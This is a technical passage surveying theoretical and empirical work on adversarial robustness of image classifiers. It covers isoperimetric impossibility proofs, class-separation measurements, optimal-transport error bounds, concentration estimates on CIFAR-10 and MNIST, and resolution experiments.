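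For an evenly filled cube, α(b) is at most e^(−πb²). If a classifier has an error rate of 1%, b₁ and b₂ are both about 1.21, so a change of 2.42 raises the error rate to 99% at any resolution. Applying the bell-curve argument directly lowers the required change to 1.86. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem gives looser numbers but covers many more spaces, including the space of rotations. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses isoperimetric inequalities for rotations to study networks with random weights.

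The theorem also covers any source whose values are independent, even if each value follows a different distribution. One example is the shuffled version of CIFAR-10, which has the same mean squared distance as the photographs. For such a source, changing about 3√N values is enough to raise an error rate of 1% to 99%. In a 32 × 32 colour image, that is 168 of the 3,072 values. The original proof shows only that such changes exist, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that an attacker can find them efficiently for these sources.

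Photographs could violate the assumption by falling into groups with gaps between them, or by varying mainly along a few wide directions. In the ten-direction model of CIFAR-10, a set that contains half of the photographs can leave 35% of them more than 1.74 away. A set that contains half of an evenly filled cube leaves less than 0.001% of the cube that far away. Mahloujifar and colleagues didn't claim that photographs satisfy the assumption, and left the question for future work. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) measured real data sets and concluded that the impossibility proofs should not end the search for more robust classifiers.

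## Distances between classes and proofs that robustness is possible

None of these impossibility proofs uses the class separation, the smallest distance between two images from different classes. Yet this distance alone determines whether a perfectly robust classifier exists.

### A rule that no small change can fool

Suppose we had a collection of every image in every class, and a rule that gives any array the label of the nearest image in the collection. Suppose also that images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart. If an attacker changes a cat image by at most ε, the result is within ε of the original but more than ε from every image in another class. The rule therefore still labels it "cat". The same argument applies to every class, so the rule's robust accuracy is 100%.

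Conversely, if an image of a cat and an image of a truck are at most 2ε apart, no classifier can be robust on both. The array halfway between them is within ε of each, so an attacker can turn either image into that array, and a classifier can give it only one label.

Neither argument depends on the typical distance between images. Photographs could lie much closer together than random arrays and still allow perfect robustness. A few near-identical pairs with different labels would rule it out, even if photographs were far apart on average. Dai and Gifford's theorem also applies to the nearest-neighbour rule, but the photographs are among the exempt arrays.

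The rule protects only against changes measured in its own norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, use two concentric spheres to show that no single boundary is safest in every norm. For spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the safest boundary in the 2-norm lies midway, 0.15 from each. By their formula, the safest boundary in the ∞-norm comes within 0.033 of the inner sphere, measured in the 2-norm.

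### Measured separations

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured class separation in the ∞-norm in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every training image and every test image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine classes. The last column below is half of the training separation. For any budget below that value, a perfectly robust classifier of the training images exists.

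| Data set | Budget used in attacks | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Budget limit for perfect robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Every budget is below its limit. The larger budget of 0.3 that attackers often use on MNIST is also below the limit for MNIST, and 8/255 would be below the limit for Restricted ImageNet.

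Yang and colleagues first cleaned two of the collections. The SVHN training set contains one image twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and a very close pair in which one image is clearly mislabelled. The researchers left out three of the 73,257 images. In Restricted ImageNet, they ignored three pictures that appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. The duplicates would have reduced the separation to zero in both collections, although they would cause a classifier to make only a few errors.

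The team also repeated the measurement with random labels. The smallest distance fell from 0.737 to 0.231 for MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 for CIFAR-10, which suggests that the closest pairs of images usually belong to the same class. But the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label hardly changed, from 0.479 with the real labels to 0.476 with random ones. So for most CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is about as close as the nearest image of any class.

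### Why a sample overstates the separation

Random labels also show that a gap between classes in a sample doesn't prove that the classes are truly separated. Classes with random labels have no true separation, because two almost identical photographs can receive different labels. But the CIFAR-10 sample is too sparse to contain a differently labeled pair closer than 0.125, so the measured gap is still twice the 0.063 that perfect robustness at 8/255 requires.

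Adding images can only reduce the smallest distance, and does so slowly. Among n images on a d-dimensional surface, the number of pairs grows as n², and the share of pairs closer than r grows as rᵈ, so the smallest distance shrinks as n^(−2/d). Halving it takes 2^(d/2) times as many images. For the 13 to 26 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, this is between 90 and 8,200 times as many. Randomly labelled photographs would therefore keep passing the test until the collection held between 4.5 million and 400 million images.

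The true separation between classes is probably smaller than the table suggests, and may be zero. For example, people can write every shape between a 1 and a 7. Yang and colleagues accept that classes may come closer together than their samples do, but argue that images this close to another class must be rare if none appear in the test sets.

Rare close pairs of images from different classes rule out perfect robustness but hardly affect robust accuracy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a formula for the lowest possible error under attack when two classes each follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1 in every direction and the centres are 10 apart, the classes overlap, so the minimum distance between them is zero. Even so, the best classifier has an error rate of only 0.13% against perturbations with a 2-norm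 of up to 2, in any number of dimensions.

### The lowest error any classifier can reach

For real images, Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate in three steps:

1. Take k images from each of two classes, and link every pair from different classes that is at most 2ε apart.
2. Find the largest number m of linked pairs that have no image in common.
3. The lowest possible error rate under attack is m/2k.

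Any classifier makes at least one error on each of the m pairs, so the error rate cannot be lower. This rate is achievable because a classical theorem about matching guarantees that removing some set of m images breaks every link, and the nearest-neighbour rule is then robust on all the remaining images. The general version of the result uses optimal transport, the mathematics of pairing one distribution with another so that the average of some quantity over the pairs is as small as possible. Here the quantity is 0 if an attacker can make the two images identical, and 1 otherwise. If C is the smallest possible average, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − C)/2.

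The team applied this to two pairs of classes, the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and cats and horses in CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images from each class. In the ∞-norm, the lowest possible error for the digits was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into uniform grey. For cats and horses, it first rose above zero at a budget of about 0.2, more than six times 8/255. The closest cat and horse were therefore about 0.4 apart, nearly twice the separation that Yang's team found in the full training set, which has far more pairs and some classes that look more alike.

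In the 2-norm, networks trained on attacked images made more errors than the best possible classifier, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Training stopped working beyond a budget of 3.8 for the digits and 1.5 for the photographs. Yet the photographs were better separated than the digits, and it took a much larger budget to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing on them. Closeness between classes therefore does not explain the networks' failures.

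With more than two classes, conflicts can involve several images at once. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) consider three equally common images from three classes. If an attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, the lowest possible error is 1/2, for a classifier that may randomize its answers. If the attacker can make all three identical, it is 2/3. Their method lists every set of conflicting images and requires the chances of classifying them correctly to add up to at most 1 within each set. The lists can become enormous, but leaving out the larger sets gave nearly the same answer at the usual budgets. Trained networks fell much further short of the optimum than in two-class problems.

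*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) presents faster algorithms based on the same principle, with tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the bounds to cross-entropy, the penalty most networks learn to minimise, which depends on the probability a network gives the correct label. When any of these methods is applied to a finite collection of images, the result is exact or nearly exact for those images only. A larger sample would contain more conflicts, so the lowest possible error for all photographs could be higher.

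### Why robustness requires localised classes

Pal and colleagues connect robustness to volume. They prove that if some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under 2-norm changes of size ε, at least one class must be localised. They scale images to fit inside a ball of radius 1 and assume that none lies within ε of its surface. The proof runs as follows:

1. The error rate under attack is an average over classes, so at least one class, say "cat", has a rate of at most δ.
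2. Call the region that the classifier labels "cat" A. Its safe core consists of the arrays that no change of size ε can move out of A. All but a share δ of the cat images lie in the core.
3. Adding every array within ε of the core gives a region that still fits inside A.
4. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result in geometry, limits how small this enlarged region can be:

(volume of A)^(1/N) ≥ (volume of core)^(1/N) + (volume of a ball of radius ε)^(1/N)

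5. Since A fits inside the ball of radius 1, the last term is at least ε × (volume of A)^(1/N). Rearranging gives

volume of core ≤ (1 − ε)^N × volume of A ≤ e^(−Nε) × volume of A

Nearly all the cat images therefore lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as N grows. If all K classes are equally common, the same holds for every class, with Kδ in place of δ.

For 32 × 32 colour images, a 2-norm change of 1.74 becomes 0.063 after scaling, so the core fills less than 10^−86 of A. But most of this shrinkage comes from the assumption about the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so for any classifier, the images at least 0.063 from the surface fill less than 10^−86 of the ball.

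The inequality for the cube that Shafahi and colleagues used avoids this assumption. If A fills at most half of the cube, the core for a change of 1.74 fills at most 7 millionths of the cube at 32 × 32. At 224 × 224, where the same change per value gives a distance of 12.2, the core fills at most 10^−204 of the cube. So robustness to a fixed mean squared error requires localised classes, but the requirement is mild for small images.

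### What is sufficient

Localisation is not enough on its own, because all the classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition:

- Each class has a set that contains at least a share 1 − δ of its images.
- At most a share γ of each class's images lie within a 2-norm distance of 2ε of the sets of the other classes.

If both hold, some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under changes of size ε. It labels an array "cat" if the array is within ε of the cat set and of no other set. Arrays that fit no class can have any label. This is the nearest-neighbour argument, modified to allow exceptions, and it doesn't depend on the volume of the sets. The team suggests that a better proof might need a distance of only ε instead of 2ε, but the halfway array rules this out in general.

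One of their examples shows why the impossibility proofs don't rule out robustness for such data. On a sphere of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, one class occupies a small cap that extends 0.1 from a pole, with its density highest at the pole. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density ceiling U is infinite, so Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee is vacuous for the class in the cap. A classifier that uses the edge of the cap as its boundary is fairly robust, even though the two classes touch. A change of 0.01 can move 10% of the first class across the edge and almost none of the second.

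### A classifier for images near flat sheets

The existence proof does not show how to find the sets, but Pal and colleagues built a classifier for one kind of data. They assumed that each class lies close to its own linear subspace, a flat sheet through the origin with far fewer dimensions than image space. An image can then be rebuilt as a weighted sum of a few training images from its own class.

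Given an image x, the classifier chooses weights that make the following as small as possible:

sum of the sizes of the weights + (λ/2) × (2-norm of the part of x left unexplained)²

The first term favours using few training images, and λ sets how closely the sum must match x. An equivalent problem is to find the point nearest to λx within a many-sided solid, each of whose faces corresponds to a training image or its negative. The classifier assigns x the majority label of the training images corresponding to the faces this point touches. The label can change only if the nearest point touches a different set of faces, so it is guaranteed throughout a flat-sided region, which can extend much further in some directions than in others.

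The team trained the classifier on 10,000 MNIST images, with every image scaled to a 2-norm of 1, and it was about 97% accurate. They compared it with randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image and guarantees that the label stays the same within a ball around the image. The accuracy that smoothing could guarantee fell below 10%, the level of guessing, for changes of about 0.06. The team then attacked the smoothed classifier using only changes within the new classifier's guaranteed regions, where the new classifier's answers cannot change. The smoothed classifier's actual accuracy fell below 10% for changes of about 0.4.

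The comparison favours the new method because it allows only changes that the new classifier is known to withstand. The team also calculated the smoothing guarantee from just 100 noisy copies of each image, which limits its radius to about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise. With 100,000 copies, the limit would be about 3.8 standard deviations.

For CIFAR-10, the method uses features computed by a neural network instead of pixels. The guarantee then covers changes to the features, but a small change to the pixels might still alter the features a lot. The new classifier is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per MNIST image.

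### Existing is not the same as learnable

The nearest-neighbour rule needs every image in every class, whereas a real classifier has to learn from a sample. Yang and colleagues trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images. At a budget of 0.031, it classified 93% of the training images correctly under attack but only 44% of the test images. Other training methods raised the test figure to 52% at best. When they also trained a network on the test images, it classified 99.99% of those images correctly under attack.

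They conclude that the shortfall comes from current training methods and that the data do not make it unavoidable. The experiment shows that a network can represent a robust classifier for these particular images, but it is weaker evidence about unseen photographs, since even randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

A shortage of data can also make robustness unlearnable for any method. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class problems that can each be solved with 100% robust accuracy, but not by learning from that many examples. The classifiers that any method learns have an average robust accuracy below 51%, barely better than guessing, even though a simple method always learns a classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. The problems are artificial,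 so the theorem does not show that the same is true of photographs.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell offer a geometric reason why learning a robust classifier might be hard. They model each class as a surface with k dimensions inside an image space with N dimensions, and call the difference, N − k, the codimension. A classifier can be accurate by correctly classifying points on the surface, but to be robust it must also correctly classify points throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface, which extends in all N dimensions.

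Training on attacked images teaches a network about balls of radius ε around the training images, which cover almost none of the tube. Suppose the surface is a flat ten-dimensional sheet in a space of 3,072 dimensions, with training images in a grid dense enough that every point on the sheet is within ε of a training image. By their formula, the balls fill less than 4 trillionths of the tube. Nearly all of the tube's volume is almost ε away from the sheet, where a ball reaches only the points almost directly above its centre. A network might still classify points outside the balls correctly, but this kind of training doesn't guarantee it.

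The nearest-neighbour rule does better here, because a training image also determines the label of points beyond its ball. For two parallel flat sheets, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a method with guarantees only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training images as the nearest-neighbour rule. This factor is 32 for k = 10 and 8,192 for k = 26.

Even the nearest-neighbour rule would need far more photographs than anyone has collected to be guaranteed robust. It is provably robust if every possible image is within (class separation − 2ε) of a training image from its own class. With Yang's figures for CIFAR-10, this is 0.212 − 0.062 = 0.150 in the ∞-norm. In the random-label measurements, the average distance from a test image to its nearest training image is about 0.475. Since nearest-neighbour distances shrink as n^(−1/d) with n training images, reducing that average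 to 0.150 would take about 3 million times as many photographs if d is 13, and 10 trillion times as many if d is 26. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so a method that exploits more of the structure of photographs could need fewer.

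## Estimates of how concentrated image datasets are

Several of the impossibility proofs assume that images show concentration of measure. Since 2019, researchers at the University of Virginia and their collaborators have tested this assumption on real image datasets. More recently, another group measured how much of image space a class of images fills.

### The region that grows most slowly

If a classifier gets 5% of photographs wrong, its error region holds 5% of photographs, and an attacker with a budget of ε can also reach it from every photograph within ε. How many photographs that adds depends on where the region lies. The quantity to estimate is the smallest possible total:

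h(α, ε) = the smallest share of images that lie in a region or within ε of it, among all regions that hold at least a share α of the images

Under the error-region definition, no classifier with an error rate of α or more can have a robust accuracy above 1 − h(α, ε). If h is 18% for some error rate and budget, the limit is 82%.

A classifier would reach this limit if it were wrong throughout the slowest-growing region and right everywhere else. Trained networks can be much less robust, because their error regions may include arrays that never occur as photographs, such as a cat overlaid with faint static. These arrays don't raise the error rate, but every photograph near them is vulnerable.

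### Searching for it in a sample

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so researchers count images in a dataset instead. If they allowed regions of any shape, the count would be meaningless. For example, a region could be made of tiny balls around 5% of the images in CIFAR-10. The nearest other image is typically almost 0.5 away in the ∞-norm, so enlarging the balls by 8/255, or 0.031, adds almost no images, and h appears to be 5%. But new photographs would almost never fall inside the balls, so the region's true probability is close to zero.

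*Empirically Measuring Concentration* proves that the counts are reliable if both the candidate regions and their enlarged versions are simple enough. The paper also tests regions defined by neural networks, which lack this guarantee, and finds that results on the images used in the search differ greatly from results on new images.

A search among simple regions may miss the slowest-growing one. Apart from sampling error, the enlarged share of any region it finds is only an upper bound on h. A better search can therefore raise the estimated limit on robust accuracy but never lower it. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) point out in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that a richer family of candidate regions is more likely to contain a slow-growing one, but it takes more images to measure and is harder to search.

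### Boxes and balls

For the ∞-norm, the 2019 team looked for regions outside a set of boxes:

1. Rank the images by their 1-norm distance to their fiftieth-nearest neighbour, which is short where images are dense.
2. Sort the densest images into T clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region.
4. Adjust the share of images used in step 2 until the error region holds about α of the collection.

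The aim is to keep errors away from dense clusters, because an error region that touches a cluster soon covers it as the region expands. The team proved that the estimate converges to the true h as T grows, if the sample has at least T⁴ images. For the 40 boxes they used on CIFAR-10, that would be 2.56 million images, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000. They note that T² images would also be enough, but the estimate would converge more slowly.

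On CIFAR-10, they found a region that holds 5.9% of new images and grows to 18.1% at a budget of 8/255. It grew to only 13.7% of the images used in the search, so the boxes had partly fitted the sample. The team compared the estimate with a network that Aleksander Madry's group had trained on attacked images. Attacks on that network succeeded for 53% of images, while the best region with a starting size similar to the network's ordinary error rate grew to 29%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the figures were much closer (10.7% and 8.3%), and the team concluded that Madry's digit classifier was near the limit.

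For the 2-norm, they built regions from balls centred on training images, adding one ball at a time. A region holding 5.1% of CIFAR-10 grew to only 6.6% at a budget of 0.98. They chose that budget because a ball of radius 0.98 has roughly the same volume as a cube of ∞-norm radius 8/255. By contrast, the isoperimetric inequality for the cube implies that at least 79% of random arrays lie within 0.98 of any region that holds 5% of them. In the 2-norm, then, photographs lack the concentration that the proofs derive for evenly filled image space.

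### Half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A half-space contains every image for which a weighted sum of the pixel values falls on one side of a threshold. With equal weights, for example, it could contain all images with an average brightness below 0.2. Its great convenience is that the distance to it has an exact formula:

p-norm distance from an image to the half-space = (amount by which its weighted sum misses the threshold) / (q-norm of the weights), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

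For the ∞-norm, q is 1, so a good half-space has weights with a small 1-norm along which the images vary widely. The team looked for such weights by taking the directions in which the images vary most and raising their entries to different powers.

The choice of half-spaces comes from a theorem about bell curves. If data follow a bell curve in every direction, the slowest-growing region in the 2-norm is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance. If the values are also independent and equally variable, the slowest-growing region in the ∞-norm is a half-space that depends on only one of them.

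This gave the team a case with a known answer. They drew 30,000 lists of 784 independent, normally distributed values and searched for a region that held half of the lists. At a budget of one standard deviation, their region grew to hold 84.18%, compared with a true minimum of 84.13%. The earlier method found no region that grew to less than 100%. For regions that initially held 5%, the half-space grew to 26.4% and the region outside the boxes to 89.8%, compared with a true minimum of 26.0%.

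On images, half-spaces also did far better:

| Data set | Approximate share in the region | ∞-norm budget | Share after enlarging, boxes | Share after enlarging, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
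| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The search with half-spaces overturned the conclusion about MNIST. At a budget of 0.3, Madry's network had a robust accuracy of 89.3%, close to the limit of 91.7% estimated with boxes. Half-spaces raised the estimated limit to 98.2%, about nine percentage points above the network's accuracy.

We learn little about photographs in particular from these ∞-norm results, because random arrays give similar ones. The region where the first value is below 0.05 contains 5% of random arrays. A change of 8/255 extends this region to values below 0.081, so it contains 8.1% of them, not much more than the 6.3% for CIFAR-10. The 2-norm results are better evidence that photographs differ from random arrays.

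### Images from a generator for each class

Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit from trained image generators instead of searching for regions. As in the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, L measures how much a generator's image can change when its list of random numbers changes. A single generator for all digits had an estimated L of 27, which is too high for the earlier theorem to give a useful guarantee for 2-norm changes of up to 3. For generators that also take the class as an input, the estimates of L fell to between 8 and 11 for digits. They were between 9 and 15 for images from ten ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 × 32.

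If a classifier has an error rate of at least α on every class, the limit is

robust accuracy ≤ 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L)

apart from a small allowance for places where the generator is less smooth than L suggests. Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With α = 15%, ε = 3 and L = 14.9, the limit is 80%. The table compares such limits with the best of the networks that the team trained on generated images and then attacked.

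| Generated images | 2-norm budget | Limit on robust accuracy | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Digits | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Digits | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet classes | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet classes | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet classes | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The team estimated L by comparing each of 1,000 lists with 2,000 random neighbours. Random neighbours rarely lie in the steepest direction, so the estimates are too low. Correcting them would raise the limits and widen the gaps.

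The team also attacked the networks using only images that the generator could produce. The networks withstood these attacks much better than unrestricted attacks, and for the ImageNet classes their accuracy came closer to the limit. This suggests that many successful attacks use arrays outside the set of natural-looking images, and these arrays don't contribute to the ordinary error rate. But the restricted attack is hard to carry out, so it may have missed some weaknesses.

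### Errors where people disagree

Measures of concentration ignore labels, so shuffling the labels of all the photographs would not change h. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that the limit therefore allows for classifiers that no training method would produce. If two classes each follow a bell curve, the slowest-growing region lies at the far end of one class, away from the border between the two. The images there are the easiest to classify, and a trained network is more likely to fail near the border.

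They therefore searched only for regions in which people often disagree about the label. Their data came from CIFAR-10H, which records the labels that many people gave to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They score each image as follows:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any one other label)

Scores range from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different one. An image officially labelled "cat" that 70% of people call a cat and 25% call a dog scores 0.55. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that the leading robust networks got wrong had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans required the region to have an average score of at least 0.17.

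For an error rate of at least 8% and a budget of 8/255, this lowered the limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the most one can hope for, but their step-by-step search, which used unions of cubes and half of the test images, is not guaranteed to find the best region. A better family of regions might raise the figure.

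Ambiguous images account for only a small part of the remaining failures. When one robust network abstained on the 2% of images with scores above 0.7, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The rise could not have exceeded 1.2 points even if the network had failed on every image it skipped.

### The gap to trained networks

As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had a robust accuracy of 73.7% at 8/255 and an ordinary error rate of 6.3%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a higher robust accuracy, 75.3%, for another network under a standard set of attacks, but RobustBench reports 73.1% for that network after stronger attacks. The table compares the top RobustBench network with the estimated limits.

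| Search | Error rate | Limit on robust accuracy | Trained network at the time | Gap then | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (2019) | 5.9% | 81.9% | 47.0% | 35 points | 8 points |
| Half-spaces (2021) | 5.2% | 93.7% | 65.9% | 28 points | 20 points |
| Uncertain labels (2021) | at least 8% | 82% | 66% | 16 points | 8 points |

The half-space estimate supersedes the one from boxes, since both measure the same quantity. In the 2-norm, the region of balls gives a limit of 94.2% at a budget of 0.49. Bunzel reports that the 20 networks on the leaderboard average 76.4% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5.

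Part of the gap arises because the limits use the error-region definition, whereas leaderboards judge every answer by the original label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained the leading network, estimate from a small test on people that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked images. Even if the network is marked wrong on all of these, they explain only about half of the 20-point gap.

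So concentration does not force CIFAR-10 classifiers to be as vulnerable as they are. But the measurements do not show that anyone can train a classifier that reaches the limit. The classifier assumed in the half-space estimate would have to correctly label every photograph outside the half-space and every altered version that stays outside it. Knowing that few photographs lie near the half-space does not help anyone learn those labels.

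### How much space a class fills

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested a different assumption, that a class's images spread widely enough through image space for its density ceiling U to stay moderate. They used three collections: VegSeed (photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (photographs of 30 dishes) and ResynthDB (pictures from ten AI image generators, with each generator counted as a class).

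For each class, they rotated the axes to match the directions in which its images vary and drew the smallest box along those axes that held all the images. They then computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / N

so the volume is e^(−λN), and e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths. A positive λ that doesn't shrink as N grows means that the class is localised, in the sense that Pal and colleagues showed is necessary for robustness.

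A box has zero volume if there are fewer images than dimensions. Because VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, the team made 100 altered copies of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing them. They made 60 copies per image for Food-30 and 36 for ResynthDB, which gave at least 30,000 images per class. The table shows the average λ across classes.

| Data set | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
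|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the mean side length of the box fell from 0.45 to 0.05 as resolution rose. Boxes around whole data sets were larger than those around single classes, but their λ was also positive, ranging from 0.43 for VegSeed at 32 × 32 to 2.46 for ResynthDB at 96 × 96.

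### When the density guarantee is empty

For a class whose box has a volume of e^(−λN), Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee of adversarial examples needs a mean squared error of roughly λ/π, which is a 2-norm change of about

ε = √(λN/π)

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show that the guarantee does not cover the small changes that fool real networks. The distances below are calculated from their λ and do not appear in their paper. For VegSeed at 32 × 32, where N is 3,072, the guarantee requires a change of √(0.80 × 3,072/π), or about 28. Two random arrays with the same N are typically only 22.6 apart.

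The typical distance between random arrays is √(N/6), so the required change exceeds it at every resolution if λ is above π/6, or 0.52. Every class in the study has a λ above this value, the lowest being 0.66 for pizza at 32 × 32. If λ is above π/4, or 0.79, the required change is more than √N/2, which is enough to turn any image into uniform mid-grey. The theorem then guarantees adversarial examples only for changes so large that no classifier could tell the classes apart. For VegSeed at 96 × 96, the required change is 160, while the longest diagonal of image space is 166.

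The values of λ are rough, especially at the higher resolutions. A 96 × 96 image has 27,648 values, almost as many as there are images per class. With so few images, the box comes out too thin in its weakest directions. Even for 30,000 independent images that followed a bell curve, this error would raise λ by about 0.4 at 96 × 96, compared with 0.03 at 32 × 32. The images used were altered copies of 300 photographs, which contain less information than independent images, so the true error could be larger. The paper describes the copies as a numerical device, not as a faithful sample of the class.

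Some of the rise in λ with resolution may therefore come from the procedure. If the images were scale invariant, like Ruderman and Bialek's woodland scenes, λ would hardly rise, because the finest detail in a large image would vary as much as the finest detail in a small one.

The boxes can also miss images. In any given direction, a new image has only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of falling outside the range of 30,000 earlier ones, but a 96 × 96 image has 27,648 directions and would fall outside the range in almost two of them on average. Most new images of that size would probably lie outside the box. Doubling every side of the box would lower λ by 0.69, to 2.22 for VegSeed at 96 × 96 and 0.11 at 32 × 32. The 32 × 32 value is below π/6, so the comparison with random arrays may not hold for small images, but it is still far above the 0.003 at which the guarantee would begin to cover the 8/255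 budget. The boxes also include corners that contain no images, which partly offsets the error from missed images. For bell-curve data, leaving out the corners would add about 0.7 to λ.

The density model of Guth and colleagues provides a check that uses no altered copies. It assigns photographs 3.36 bits per value, compared with 8 for random arrays, so the average logarithm of the density is about (8 − 3.36) × ln 2, or 3.2, per value. U is the ceiling on a class's density, and its logarithm cannot be lower than the class's average, so at least one class of photographs has a U of about e^(3.2N) or more. For that class, the guarantee would require a change longer than the diagonal of image space.

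A class may still be vulnerable to adversarial examples when the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to test whether real classes are far enough apart. The networks they attacked were typically fooled by changes with mean squared errors between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, thousands of times smaller than any change the theorem covers.

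## Experiments that change image resolution

The density theorem does not explain why tiny changes fool real networks, but experiments can test whether the number of dimensions, N, contributes. Varying the resolution is the natural test because it changes N while the picture still shows the same thing. Comparing MNIST with ImageNet changes N too, but also the subject, colours and number of classes.

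When the side of an image grows from 64 to 400 pixels, typical 2-norm distances between images become about 6.25 times as large. If the change needed to fool a network also grows 6.25-fold, its MSE stays the same, and the network is as robust as before relative to typical distances. If the 2-norm of the needed change stays the same, its MSE falls by a factor of 6.25², or about 39. Most measured results lie between these two cases, and in a few the network is less robust than in either case.

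### Enlarging digits by copying pixels

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits without adding information by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2 the images are 56 × 56, and with b = 4 they are 112 × 112, so the number of pixels N rises from 784 to 3,136 and then 12,544.

The team proved that enlargement cannot make the digits fundamentally harder or easier to defend. The reason is that a classifier for either size can be turned into one for the other:

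1. Take any classifier for small digits. To classify an enlarged digit, average each block and apply the small classifier. Averaging divides the 2-norm of any change by at least b, so if the small classifier withstands a change of ε, the new one withstands a change of bε.
2. Take any classifier for enlarged digits. To classify a small digit, copy its pixels and apply the large classifier. A change of ε to the small digit becomes a change of exactly bε, so if the large classifier withstands bε, the new one withstands ε.

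The best achievable robustness therefore grows in proportion to b in the 2-norm, as typical distances do, and stays the same when measured by MSE. The same two steps show that it also stays the same in the ∞-norm.

Ordinary networks fell short of this and became far easier to fool as the digits grew, although Shafahi and colleagues changed only the final layer to fit the larger input. Since the theorem rules out the images as the cause, they attributed this to the training process. Networks trained on attacked images behaved as the theorem allows. In a plot of the share of fooled images against the size of the change, the curve for 112 × 112 digits was twice as wide as the one for 56 × 56, which was twice as wide as the one for 28 × 28.

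Shafahi and colleagues suspected from these curves that the networks trained on attacked images were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weak evidence for this, because a network that averages each block and then applies a poor classifier would also produce it. In the later half-space searches on MNIST, the estimated limit was well above a similar network's accuracy, at least in the ∞-norm.

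Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10. A 56 × 56 digit has about as many values as a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without training on attacked images. The team concluded that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability. They attributed the difference to a lower density ceiling U for CIFAR-10, whose neighbouring pixels are less alike.

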